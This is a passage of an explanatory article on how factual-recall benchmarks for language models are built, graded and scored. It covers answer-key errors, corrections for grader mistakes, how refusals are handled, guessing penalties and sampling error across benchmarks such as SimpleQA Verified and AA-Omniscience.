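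The test asks a model to give every version of the answer it knows. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 gave at least one documented answer, with no serious error, to 97% or 98% of the questions, but gave every documented answer to only about half. They tended to leave out the version that fewer web documents supported. In an ordinary closed-book test, they would therefore lose marks when the key came from a page with the less common version. The questions were chosen because their sources conflict, so the results don't indicate how often this happens in PreciseWikiQA or FACTS Parametric. They do show that when a strong model's answer to an obscure question is marked wrong, a respectable source may still support it.

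### From SimpleQA to SimpleQA Verified

Wei and colleagues took more care over the SimpleQA answer key than most benchmark makers do. Besides having two people answer each question independently, they used ChatGPT to look for missing units or multiple answers, and required the supporting links to come from at least two different websites. When a third person later answered 1,000 of the questions, the grader rejected 56 answers, and Wei and colleagues read them all. The grader had wrongly rejected 15, seven were incomplete, and six contradicted the source that the person had cited. The other 28 exposed faults in the questions or the key, such as a disagreement between Wikipedia and history.com about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. OpenAI therefore estimated the dataset's error rate at about 3%.

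Haas and colleagues at Google later cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000 to make SimpleQA Verified. The table shows the size of the set and Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score at each step. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
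| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meaning | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions from sites that restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolve conflicting sources (other than numbers) | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Resolve conflicting sources (numbers) | 1,073 | 56.5 |
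| Add accepted ranges to numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Most of the cuts were made to reduce repetition, not to remove wrong answers. The question writers had often reused a page or a formula, so a few narrow subjects counted heavily in the score. SimpleQA had 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, eight about the codes of Indian transport offices and seven about which episode of *South Park* contained some event. Haas and colleagues first kept only one question per source page. They then compared the questions' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and removed near-duplicates. They also compared the words the questions shared, giving rare words the most weight, and reviewed the closest matches by hand.

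Haas and colleagues removed another 809 questions because they relied on websites whose owners had told AI companies' crawlers to keep out. This was sensible because an obscure fact may appear on very few sites, and a model whose developer respects the owner's wishes may never have seen it. They then removed more questions to balance the types of answer and, secondarily, the topics. The original set had leaned towards dates, people's names, and science and technology.

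Haas and colleagues then compared sources, using models with search tools as well as the original links. They corrected what they could and removed about 12% of the remaining questions. That is four times OpenAI's estimate of the error rate, but some of the removed questions may have had correct keys, since sources can disagree even when the key is right. When choosing between similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. This preference raises the share of faulty keys, as the adversarial filter in FACTS Parametric does.

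The repairs raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 4.4 points between the balancing step and the addition of accepted ranges, with no change to the model. Nearly half of the gain came from the ranges alone. Haas and colleagues then removed 73 questions that all the leading models could answer, which brought the score back down to 55.6. Comparing only the first and last rows would therefore suggest that the cleaning had made almost no difference.

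The new question set changed the comparison between models. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on it than on the old set, Claude Opus 4 dropped 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 dropped 4.4, while o4-mini gained 2.9. GPT-4o was one of the three models used to pick the hard questions, and the two Claude models are successors of another of the three. The third was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lost only 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Cleaning the answer key improved the test for every model, but the choice of hard questions did not affect all models equally.

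### What the grader has to decide

SimpleQA's grader is a version of ChatGPT that receives the question, the answer key and the reply, and marks the reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names him and adds the minutes of his goals is correct. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect because it contradicts the key, and a reply that suggests looking it up online counts as not attempted.

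Haas and colleagues rewrote the grader's instructions after finding replies that it marked inconsistently. The grader must now mark only the part that answers the question and ignore everything else unless it contradicts the key. The reply about the governor of Assam is therefore correct, whatever it adds about his later months in office. If a reply lists several candidates without settling on one, the grader must mark it as not attempted, so a model can't earn credit by listing guesses. The instructions also include more examples of indirect refusals. In one such refusal, a model was asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, and it replied that the show never gives an exact number, although the key's answer is seven. This reply is partly a refusal and partly a false claim about the show, and the old grader marked it inconsistently.

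The old instructions required numbers to match to the last significant figure. The new key gives a range for each numerical answer. Small counts must still match exactly, but medium-sized quantities may be off by about 1% and very large ones by about 5%. For the question "What is the exact number of visitors who visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018?", the key has 2,111,578, and the grader now accepts anything between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157. It rightly accepts one model's answer of 2,111,532, but it would also accept a guess of 2.2 million, even though the question asks for the exact number.

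In PreciseWikiQA, the grader, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, first decides whether the reply is a refusal. If it isn't, the grader marks it as correct, incorrect or unverifiable. Bang and colleagues count unverifiable replies as hallucinations because every question has an answer on the page. FACTS Parametric adds a fourth grade, "unknown", to the three in SimpleQA. Unlike "unverifiable", which is a judgment about the reply, "unknown" means that the grader cannot tell whether the reply and the key agree. Cheng and colleagues found that this option made the other grades more accurate. Replies with either grade are not counted as correct.

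Cheng and colleagues have Gemini 2.5 Pro grade each reply three times and average the results. Averaging reduces random variation between gradings but doesn't correct a mistake the grader makes every time, such as always rejecting a particular spelling of a name.

Bang and colleagues found that their grader was right about refusals 96.67% of the time and about correctness 95.56%. Wei and colleagues read 300 of their grader's marks, 100 of each kind, and disagreed with two. In ElephantBench, where a reply must cover several answers, the grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of marks, depending on which model wrote the replies. Grading seems easier when there is only one answer, but even then a typical grader gets a few marks per hundred wrong.

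### Correcting a score for grading errors

The effect of these mistakes depends on how accurate the model is. Let *p* be the true share of correct replies. The grader's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of correct replies that it accepts, and its specificity, *t*, is the share of wrong replies that it rejects. Among all the replies, the grader accepts *ps* that are correct and (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*) that are wrong. The observed accuracy, *a*, is the sum:

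*a* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives *a* = *p*(*s* + *t* − 1) + (1 − *t*), and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*a* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect diagnostic test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for tests graded by a language model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula, assuming *s* + *t* is not 1. If the sum is 1, the grader accepts right and wrong replies equally often, so its marks contain no information about accuracy.

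We can apply the formula to PreciseWikiQA by assuming that *s* and *t* both equal the grader's overall accuracy of 95.56% and counting only the questions that each model attempted. GPT-4o's observed accuracy then rises only from 54.9% to 55.3%, because the two kinds of grading mistake nearly cancel when about half of the replies are wrong. Llama-3.1-405B rises from 73.2% to 75.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B falls from 14.8% to 11.3%. The correction therefore widens the gap between the strongest and weakest of these models from about 58 points to 64.

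The observed score is too high when *p* is below (1 − *t*) / (2 − *s* − *t*) and too low when *p* is above it. If *s* and *t* are equal, this threshold is 50%. Lee and colleagues give the example of a lenient grader that accepts 90% of correct replies but rejects only 70% of wrong ones, and so overstates the accuracy of any model whose true accuracy is below 75%.

The correction assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this as the condition for reusing one set of estimates across models. The condition could easily fail. Suppose a terse model and a rambling one are both right 95% of the time, and the grader rejects 98% of wrong replies from each. If it accepts 98% of the terse model's correct replies but only 95% of the rambling model's, they will score 93.2% and 90.4%. Applying the same correction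 to both would still leave a gap between their scores, even though they are equally accurate.

### When errors are rare

If two models answer 99% and 98% of questions correctly, a grader with the same 95.56% sensitivity and specificity will give them error rates of 5.4% and 6.3%. The second model makes twice as many mistakes as the first, but its reported error rate is only about a sixth higher, because most of the reported errors for both models are correct answers that the grader marked wrong.

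Faults in the key make this worse. If 2.8% of the keys are wrong, as in the sample from PreciseWikiQA, a model that always answered correctly would have a reported error rate of about 7%. Small differences between models near that level could reflect how often their answers match a faulty key. A model can even get credit for repeating an error from Wikipedia, since it was probably trained on the same page.

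None of this undermines Bang and colleagues' results, because the lowest hallucination rate among their 13 models was 27%. It matters more for ElephantBench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro failed outright on 2.2% of the questions and GPT-5.5 on 2.7%, a difference of five questions out of 1,094. People disagreed with the grader on 7% to 10% of the marks they checked. Many of those disagreements may have been about full or partial credit, which wouldn't affect the failures, but a handful of disputed failures could reverse the two models' order.

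In principle, the formula can recover the true error rate. In practice, *s* and *t* have to come from replies that people have also marked, and those estimates are uncertain. With *n* test questions, *m*₁ correct replies and *m*₀ wrong replies marked by hand, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected accuracy as approximately

[ *a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₀ + *p*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ] / (*s* + *t* − 1)²

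The first term is the ordinary sampling error of the test, and the other two come from uncertainty about the grader. When *p* is close to 1, the wrong replies hardly matter and the last term dominates. For the model that is right 98% of the time, a test of 5,000 questions with 200 hand-marked replies of each kind gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3 points either side of the estimate, which is more than the 2% error rate the test is supposed to measure. Narrowing the interval to 1 point either side would take over 4,000 hand-marked correct replies, which would leave little reason to use an automatic grader.

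*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the denominator, *s* + *t* − 1, is small. The denominator for the PreciseWikiQA grader is large enough, at about 0.91, but the correction is still unreliable because the true error rate is smaller than the uncertainty about *s*.

Having people read only the replies that the grader rejected takes much less work. For the 98% model, they would read about 310 of the 5,000 replies and find nearly all of the faulty keys that lowered the model's score, as well as the grader's wrong rejections. Wei and colleagues did the same with the 56 rejected answers in their check of SimpleQA. The method misses wrong replies that the grader accepted, but there are few of those when a model is wrong only 2% of the time, perhaps four or five in the whole test.

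### Google's part in its own leaderboard

Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers for FACTS Parametric and grades the replies. The two highest-scoring models are Gemini 3 Pro, with 76.4% correct, and Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, with 63.2%. Grok 4, from xAI, is third with 58.5%. Google's models may benefit from having a Google model write the key and grade the replies. A mistake that Gemini makes consistently could end up in the key, and the grader might be more likely to accept phrasing that resembles its own.

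Cheng and colleagues had three people check every draft answer against the web, which should remove most of Gemini's mistakes from the key. But the checkers saw the draft first, and a plausible answer with a supporting link is easy to accept. SimpleQA's check was stricter because a second person answered each question without seeing the first person's answer.

Filtering with open-weight models keeps Google's competitors from automatically scoring zero, but it doesn't affect who wrote the answer key or who grades the replies.

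The most direct test of the grader used a mixed panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4, each of which graded the replies once. The ranking of the models stayed the same. Strong favouritism would probably have changed it, although Gemini still had one of the three votes and the gaps between the models' scores may have changed.

The size of Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Grok 4 is further evidence that it is more accurate. If the two were equally accurate, the grader would have had to accept about 43% of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong replies to give it a score of 76.4%. That is hard to believe when the grader only has to compare a short reply with a short key. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Grok 4 is less secure, since accepting 11% of its wrong replies would be enough to produce it. Google's models also don't all do well. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 30.6% right, far behind GPT-5 with 55.7%.

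Gemini 2.5 Pro also did well when OpenAI supplied both the questions and the grader. On the original SimpleQA, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, Haas and colleagues reported F1 scores of 55.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50.5 for GPT-5 and 50.0 for o3. This comparison has its own bias, because the question writers kept only questions that at least one OpenAI model got wrong, and later OpenAI models may share some of the same gaps in knowledge.

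Gemini's drafts shaped the choice of questions, since any question for which it found no supported answer dropped out. Neither the human checks nor the mixed panel addresses this. If the facts Gemini fails to find are also ones it fails to recall, the set lacks some of the questions that would have been hardest for Google's models. Measuring this effect would require having another company's model draft answers to the same initial pool and comparing scores on the two resulting sets.

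## Handling refusals and computing the score

A grader sorts replies into correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. The benchmark's score combines the three counts and depends heavily on the penalty for a refusal.

Two models that Bang and colleagues tested on PreciseWikiQA in 2025 show how much the handling of refusals matters. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 4.13% of the questions and got 45.15% of its attempts wrong. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B refused 56.77% and got 26.84% of its attempts wrong. Out of every 1,000 questions, GPT-4o therefore answered 526 correctly and 433 wrongly, while Llama answered 316 correctly and 116 wrongly.

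### The formulas

Let *C*, *W* and *R* be the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, and let *N* be the total number of questions.

| Measure | Formula | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | *R* / *N* | 4% | 57% |
| Accuracy | *C* / *N* | 53% | 32% |
| Accuracy when attempted | *C* / (*C* + *W*) | 55% | 73% |
| Hallucination rate (HalluLens) | *W* / (*C* + *W*) | 45% | 27% |
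| Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) | *W* / (*W* + *R*) | 91% | 17% |
| F-score | 2*C* / (*N* + *C* + *W*) | 54 | 44 |
| Net score | 100 × (*C* − *W*) / *N* | 9 | 20 |

GPT-4o has the higher accuracy and F-score, but Llama has the higher net score and the lower hallucination rate by either definition. Neither model is better in general, because the formulas differ in how much they penalize a wrong answer.

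Bang and colleagues call the refusal rate the "false refusal rate", because a model trained on the Wikipedia pages should be able to answer every question. A reply counts as a refusal if the model declines because it lacks knowledge or information or is unsure. A reply that tries to correct the question does not count, since the questions are valid.

Accuracy counts a refusal as a failure, so we can calculate it by multiplying the two published rates. GPT-4o attempted 95.87% of the questions and got 54.85% of those right, which gives an accuracy of 52.6%. Llama attempted 43.23% and got 73.16% of those right, which gives 31.6%.

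The hallucination rate in HalluLens excludes refusals. A model that answered one question correctly and refused the other 4,999 would have a hallucination rate of 0%, so the rate means little without the refusal rate.

The second hallucination rate comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test built for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its questions draw on academic and industry sources and are not limited to Wikipedia. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which includes those it declined and those it answered partially. PreciseWikiQA has no grade for partial answers. The rate is a reasonable measure of whether a model admits what it doesn't know, but its name is easy to misread as the share of all answers that were false. GPT-4o's rate was 91%, although it was wrong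 on 43% of all the questions.

A model that never refuses has an AA-Omniscience hallucination rate of 100% even if it makes only one mistake in a thousand questions. But a model can get a very low rate by refusing nearly everything. Of the 13 models in the HalluLens table, the small Llama-3.1-8B gave the fewest correct answers (8.7%), yet it would have the lowest AA-Omniscience rate, about 9%, because it refused 83% of the questions. Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of its leaderboard.

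The rate can even get worse when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its rate is 20%, because it answered 10 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, the rate rises to 10/30, or 33%, although it still gets only 10 wrong. Anyone using this rate should therefore read it together with accuracy.

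The F-score is the F1 used for SimpleQA Verified, and the table gives its simplest form. Its penalty for wrong guesses is fairly small. If a model guesses instead of refusing, with a probability *p* of being right, the numerator rises by 2*p* on average and the denominator by 1. Guessing therefore raises the F-score on average whenever *p* is more than half the current score. At a score of 54, like GPT-4o's, a guess with a 28% chance of being right is enough.

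Two models can have the same F-score but very different error rates. Llama-3.1-405B and Llama-3.3-70B, a later Meta model, both have an F-score of 44 on PreciseWikiQA, but Llama-3.3-70B gave 401 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, more than three times as many as Llama-3.1-405B. The net score is about 0 for Llama-3.3-70B and 20 for Llama-3.1-405B.

### Asking a model to guess

Part of the difference in accuracy between GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B comes from how often each refused to answer. We can roughly estimate how large this part could be by comparing two 70B Llama models. Llama-3.1-70B refused 52% of the questions, and its successor, Llama-3.3-70B, refused 20%. Per 1,000 questions, the successor gave 98 more correct answers and 223 more wrong ones, so about 30% of the additional answers were right, if we ignore any other differences between the two models. If Llama-3.1-405B had guessed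 on all the questions it refused and been right equally often, its accuracy would have been about 49%, not far below GPT-4o's 53%.

Bang and colleagues found that the Llama and Claude models refused more often on questions from the most obscure pages. Llama-3.1-405B's hallucination rate stayed fairly constant from the easiest pages to the hardest, while GPT-4o's rose on the hard ones. Llama-3.1-405B seems to have refused more often on questions it would have answered incorrectly.

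Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, faced the same problem in its runs of SimpleQA Verified. It originally gave models only the question, with no other instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the 1,000 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Haiku's accuracy could not have been higher than 18%, even if every answer it gave was correct.

On August 27, 2026, Epoch AI began adding an instruction to each question. The instruction opens with "This is a guessing game, not a test", says there is no penalty for being wrong, and asks for a single best guess. Epoch AI developed the wording with Generality Labs, after trying nine instructions and the question alone on 12 models. The average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1% among the models it retested. Epoch AI withdrew all scores measured without the instruction.

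Accuracy on the bare question reflects both what a model can recall and how sure it has to be before it answers, which depends partly on how its developer trained it. This is closer to ordinary use, since few people tell a chatbot that they are playing a guessing game. Adding the instruction makes accuracy a better measure of recall alone, because a model's caution no longer lowers its score. But the score then includes some lucky guesses, and it doesn't show whether the model would have admitted that it was unsure. Users need to know whether a model admits uncertainty when they decide whether to trust its answer, so an Epoch AI score is a poor guide to how often a model misleads people.

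Epoch AI reports plain accuracy because it is easier to interpret than Google's F-score. The choice has hardly mattered since the prompt changed, because when a model attempts every question, *C* + *W* equals *N*, and accuracy, accuracy when attempted and the F-score are all the same.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models still hallucinate partly because of how tests are usually marked. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has barely seen. Under idealised assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that the hallucination rate on such facts after pretraining should be at least about the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays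 wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. But most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a refusal. A guess with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so never refusing gives the highest expected score. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Since developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, they will tend to prefer versions that guess when they are uncertain.

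*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model about the penalty. The person who sets the test chooses a confidence threshold *t*, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A correct answer still earns one point and a refusal zero. The expected score for an attempt is then

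*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by 1 − *t*, which is positive, gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, and this simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering is therefore better than refusing exactly when the model's chance of being right is above the threshold. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip.)

For example, a model might assign a 60% probability to a name being the correct answer to the PreciseWikiQA question about who played flute on "Living in the Material World". The table shows the model's expected score if it gives that name.

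| Threshold | Penalty | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Refuse |
| 90% | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Refuse |

The net score in AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer. Of the two older models, GPT-4o scores higher than Llama-3.1-405B if the penalty is below about 0.66 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 40%, and Llama scores higher if the penalty is above that. At a threshold of 75%, GPT-4o would score −77 per 100 questions and Llama −3, so a model that refused every question would beat both. This is a harsh way to judge them, since they were not told about a penalty.

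Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in some exams for people, such as earlier versions of the American SAT. The newer part of the proposal is to state the scoring rule in the prompt, which Kalai and colleagues call an "open rubric". A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is large, as students do.

The 2026 article tested whether this would change a developer's incentives. It added a simple safeguard against hallucination to four models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to respond if they disagreed. When told that errors carried no penalty, the model instead picked the better of its two answers. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly.

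| Model | Bare question | Bare question, with safeguard | Told errors cost nothing | Told errors cost nothing, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 71% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 50% | 51% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 49% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 46% | 47% |

When the prompt contained only the question, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy for every model, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out. When the prompt also included the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty tested. With a penalty of 1, for instance, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question.

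Changing only the prompt raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by nine points. The model's published scores imply that it had declined about a third of the bare questions. Epoch AI changed its prompt because of the same effect.

### Objections to the penalty

The arithmetic behind the argument about marking is sound, but it is harder to show that marking causes models to bluff. The experiment shows which version of a model would score better, but not which version developers choose. Claude Haiku 4.5 is evidence against a strong form of the claim. Anthropic released it even though it declined 82% of SimpleQA Verified's questions, which greatly lowered its accuracy on the bare question. At least some developers therefore accept lower scores in return for more caution.

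Another objection is that the threshold is arbitrary. A wrong date in a pub quiz matters less than a wrong weight limit for a lift, so no single penalty suits every user. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* accepts this but argues that answers can still be marked objectively as long as the prompt states the threshold. Using several thresholds is better still, because a good model should refuse more as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration", and a tester can check it by comparing error rates across thresholds.

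The four models in the 2026 experiment refused more often at higher thresholds, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, each of them scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by refusing every question. Training may not fix this easily. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that training with one fixed penalty gives a model one attitude to risk, which it can't adapt to what a user wants. An earlier method that put the threshold in the prompt failed to teach models to behave differently at different thresholds. The paper proposes a new method to solve this.

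Users also rarely state a confidence threshold. A model may abstain when unsure if the prompt gives the penalty for a wrong answer, but still guess when someone simply asks a question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rule are more realistic in this respect. It seems sensible to run both kinds of test, to see whether a model can abstain when given a rule and whether it still does so without one.

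The three categories are also crude. If a model correctly answers "sometime in autumn" to a question about a birthday, the answer is useful, but a grader whose answer key has an exact date must mark it as wrong or as a refusal. A date that is off by a day gets the same score as one that is off by a century.

Finally, large penalties magnify errors in the answer key. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer loses 3 points out of 100 under plain accuracy. With a penalty of 9, it loses 30, because on each of those questions it misses the point it should have earned and loses nine more. High thresholds therefore require a much more accurate key than most benchmarks have.

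A simpler alternative is to report accuracy and a hallucination rate side by side and let readers decide how much each matters. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers some support for reporting them separately. In several of the leading models it examined, higher accuracy did not go with less hallucination or with better calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model with only 4 billion parameters could be about as well calibrated as the leading ones. One possible reason is that deciding when to decline is easy for a model with no information about a subject, and harder for a model with some, because the right choice then varies from question to question.

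### Sampling error

A score also depends on which questions happened to be in the test. If the questions are a random sample and a model's true accuracy is *p*, the standard error of its measured accuracy on *n* questions is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The measured accuracy will be within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time. This margin is widest when accuracy is 50%.

| True accuracy | 1,000 questions | 5,000 questions |
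|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±3.1 points | ±1.4 points |
| 70% | ±2.8 points | ±1.3 points |
| 90% | ±1.9 points | ±0.8 points |

Using five times as many questions cuts the margin of error by a little more than half. When two models are tested on separate samples, the difference between their scores is less certain than either score. For two models with about 70% accuracy, the margin of error on that difference is 4.0 points with 1,000 questions each and 1.8 points with 5,000 each.

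Testing both models on the same questions usually reduces the margin of error on the gap between their scores, because many questions are easy or hard for both and so don't affect the gap. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions and get the same mark on 900. On the other 100, one model is right 60 times and the other 40 times. The gap is two points and its margin of error is also about two points, so the difference could still, just barely, be due to luck.

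Refusals make hallucination rates less precise, because the HalluLens formula uses only the questions a model attempted. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted about 180 of the 1,000 bare questions in SimpleQA Verified. If half of those answers were wrong, the margin of error on its hallucination rate would be about 7 points either way. Llama-3.1-405B attempted about 2,160 questions in each set of 5,000, so its margin would be about 2 points.

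These margins cover only the random variation in which questions were sampled. They don't include errors from faulty answer keys or grading mistakes, which adding more questions doesn't reduce.

### Scores in late 2026

The best models still get a substantial share of hard closed-book questions wrong or decline them. Gemini 3 Pro leads the FACTS Parametric results at 76.4%, but those results are a year old and leave out every model released since. Epoch AI's SimpleQA Verified scores from before August 27, 2026 are no longer comparable with its new ones. Epoch AI also suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on the test's questions and answers, a problem known as contamination.

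Artificial Analysis' more recent *AA-Omniscience v1.1* has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000 in the original version, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and those it had already published, corrected others and added new ones. As a result, most models score lower on the new version.

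On November 1, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% and 11%.

Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 differ in much the same way as Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o did. Fable's net score of 46 and accuracy of 68% imply that it was wrong on about 22% of the questions and declined or partly answered the other 10%, so its AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is roughly 70%. Carbon's net score and hallucination rate together imply that it was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on only 5%. Someone who can check the answers might prefer Fable because it gets more of them right, but Carbon would be safer for someone who can't check them.

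Gemini 4 Argon's net score is not among the top three, so despite its 4%, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

With 3,000 questions, each asked once, the margin of error on these net scores is 2 to 3 points. The two-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 could easily be due to chance, but Carbon's six-point lead over Opus probably isn't.

Progress has been fast. When the original test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored slightly above zero, which means they gave barely more correct answers than wrong ones. Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, but the newer questions are harder for most models, so the change of questions doesn't explain the rise.

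Artificial Analysis also compared scores on the questions it publishes with scores on those it keeps private. Across 86 models, the average net score differed by 0.2 points, so at the launch of v1.1 in October 2026 there was no sign that models had an advantage on the published questions.

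## Working out what a wrong answer shows about the model

The band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. If a model is asked which famous band played its first gig there and names the wrong one, it may never have learned the fact. Or it may have learned the fact but failed to recall it, or it might have answered correctly if the question had been worded differently. If the fact on a Wikipedia page has changed, the model may have learned an older version.

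A single question can rarely separate these explanations. A changed page is the easiest to spot because Wikipedia keeps its old versions. A reply that matches an old version probably comes from it or from another text of the same age. The date of an event can also explain an error. For example, a model whose training data end before December 2024 cannot have learned the answer to a question about a museum loan that month. A tester can check whether the wording caused the error by rephrasing the question. But a model gives the same wrong name whether it never learned a fact or can't recall it, so telling these two apart takes a different kind of test.

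### Testing whether a model learned a fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, WikiProfile, built from 2,150 facts in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money.

Two tasks test whether the fact is encoded, meaning stored in the model's parameters. The first gives the model the paragraph up to the words "along with bassist" and has the model continue it. This resembles pretraining, but chatbots are later trained to answer questions and may continue the passage in some other plausible way. The second task therefore replaces the paragraph's last sentence with a question about the bassist's name.

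Four more questions test recall without the paragraph. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions name him and ask for the band. Each pair has one question close to Wikipedia's wording and one in casual language. All four also have multiple-choice versions.

The model answers each prompt eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the replies. The model passes a question if more than half of its replies are correct, not counting refusals and partial answers. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tasks, and as known if it passes all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues run the recall questions with and without thinking, the intermediate text a model produces before its answer. They don't allow thinking in the encoding tasks, because the model might then work out a fact it had not stored.

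The combinations give five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for four of the 13 models. Together, the 13 models gave more than 4 million replies. The Gemma models are small open-weight models from Google.

| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
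| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, however, GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26%.

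A model can give a wrong answer because it never encoded the fact or because it encoded the fact but failed to recall it. By this measure, Gemma 3 1B had not encoded most of what it got wrong. The strongest models had encoded most of the facts that they did not know even with thinking, including three quarters for GPT-5 and 87% for Gemini 3 Pro. The distinction matters to developers because a larger model or more training text can supply missing facts, while failures of recall need changes to later training or to how the model answers.

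### Rare facts, reverse questions and thinking

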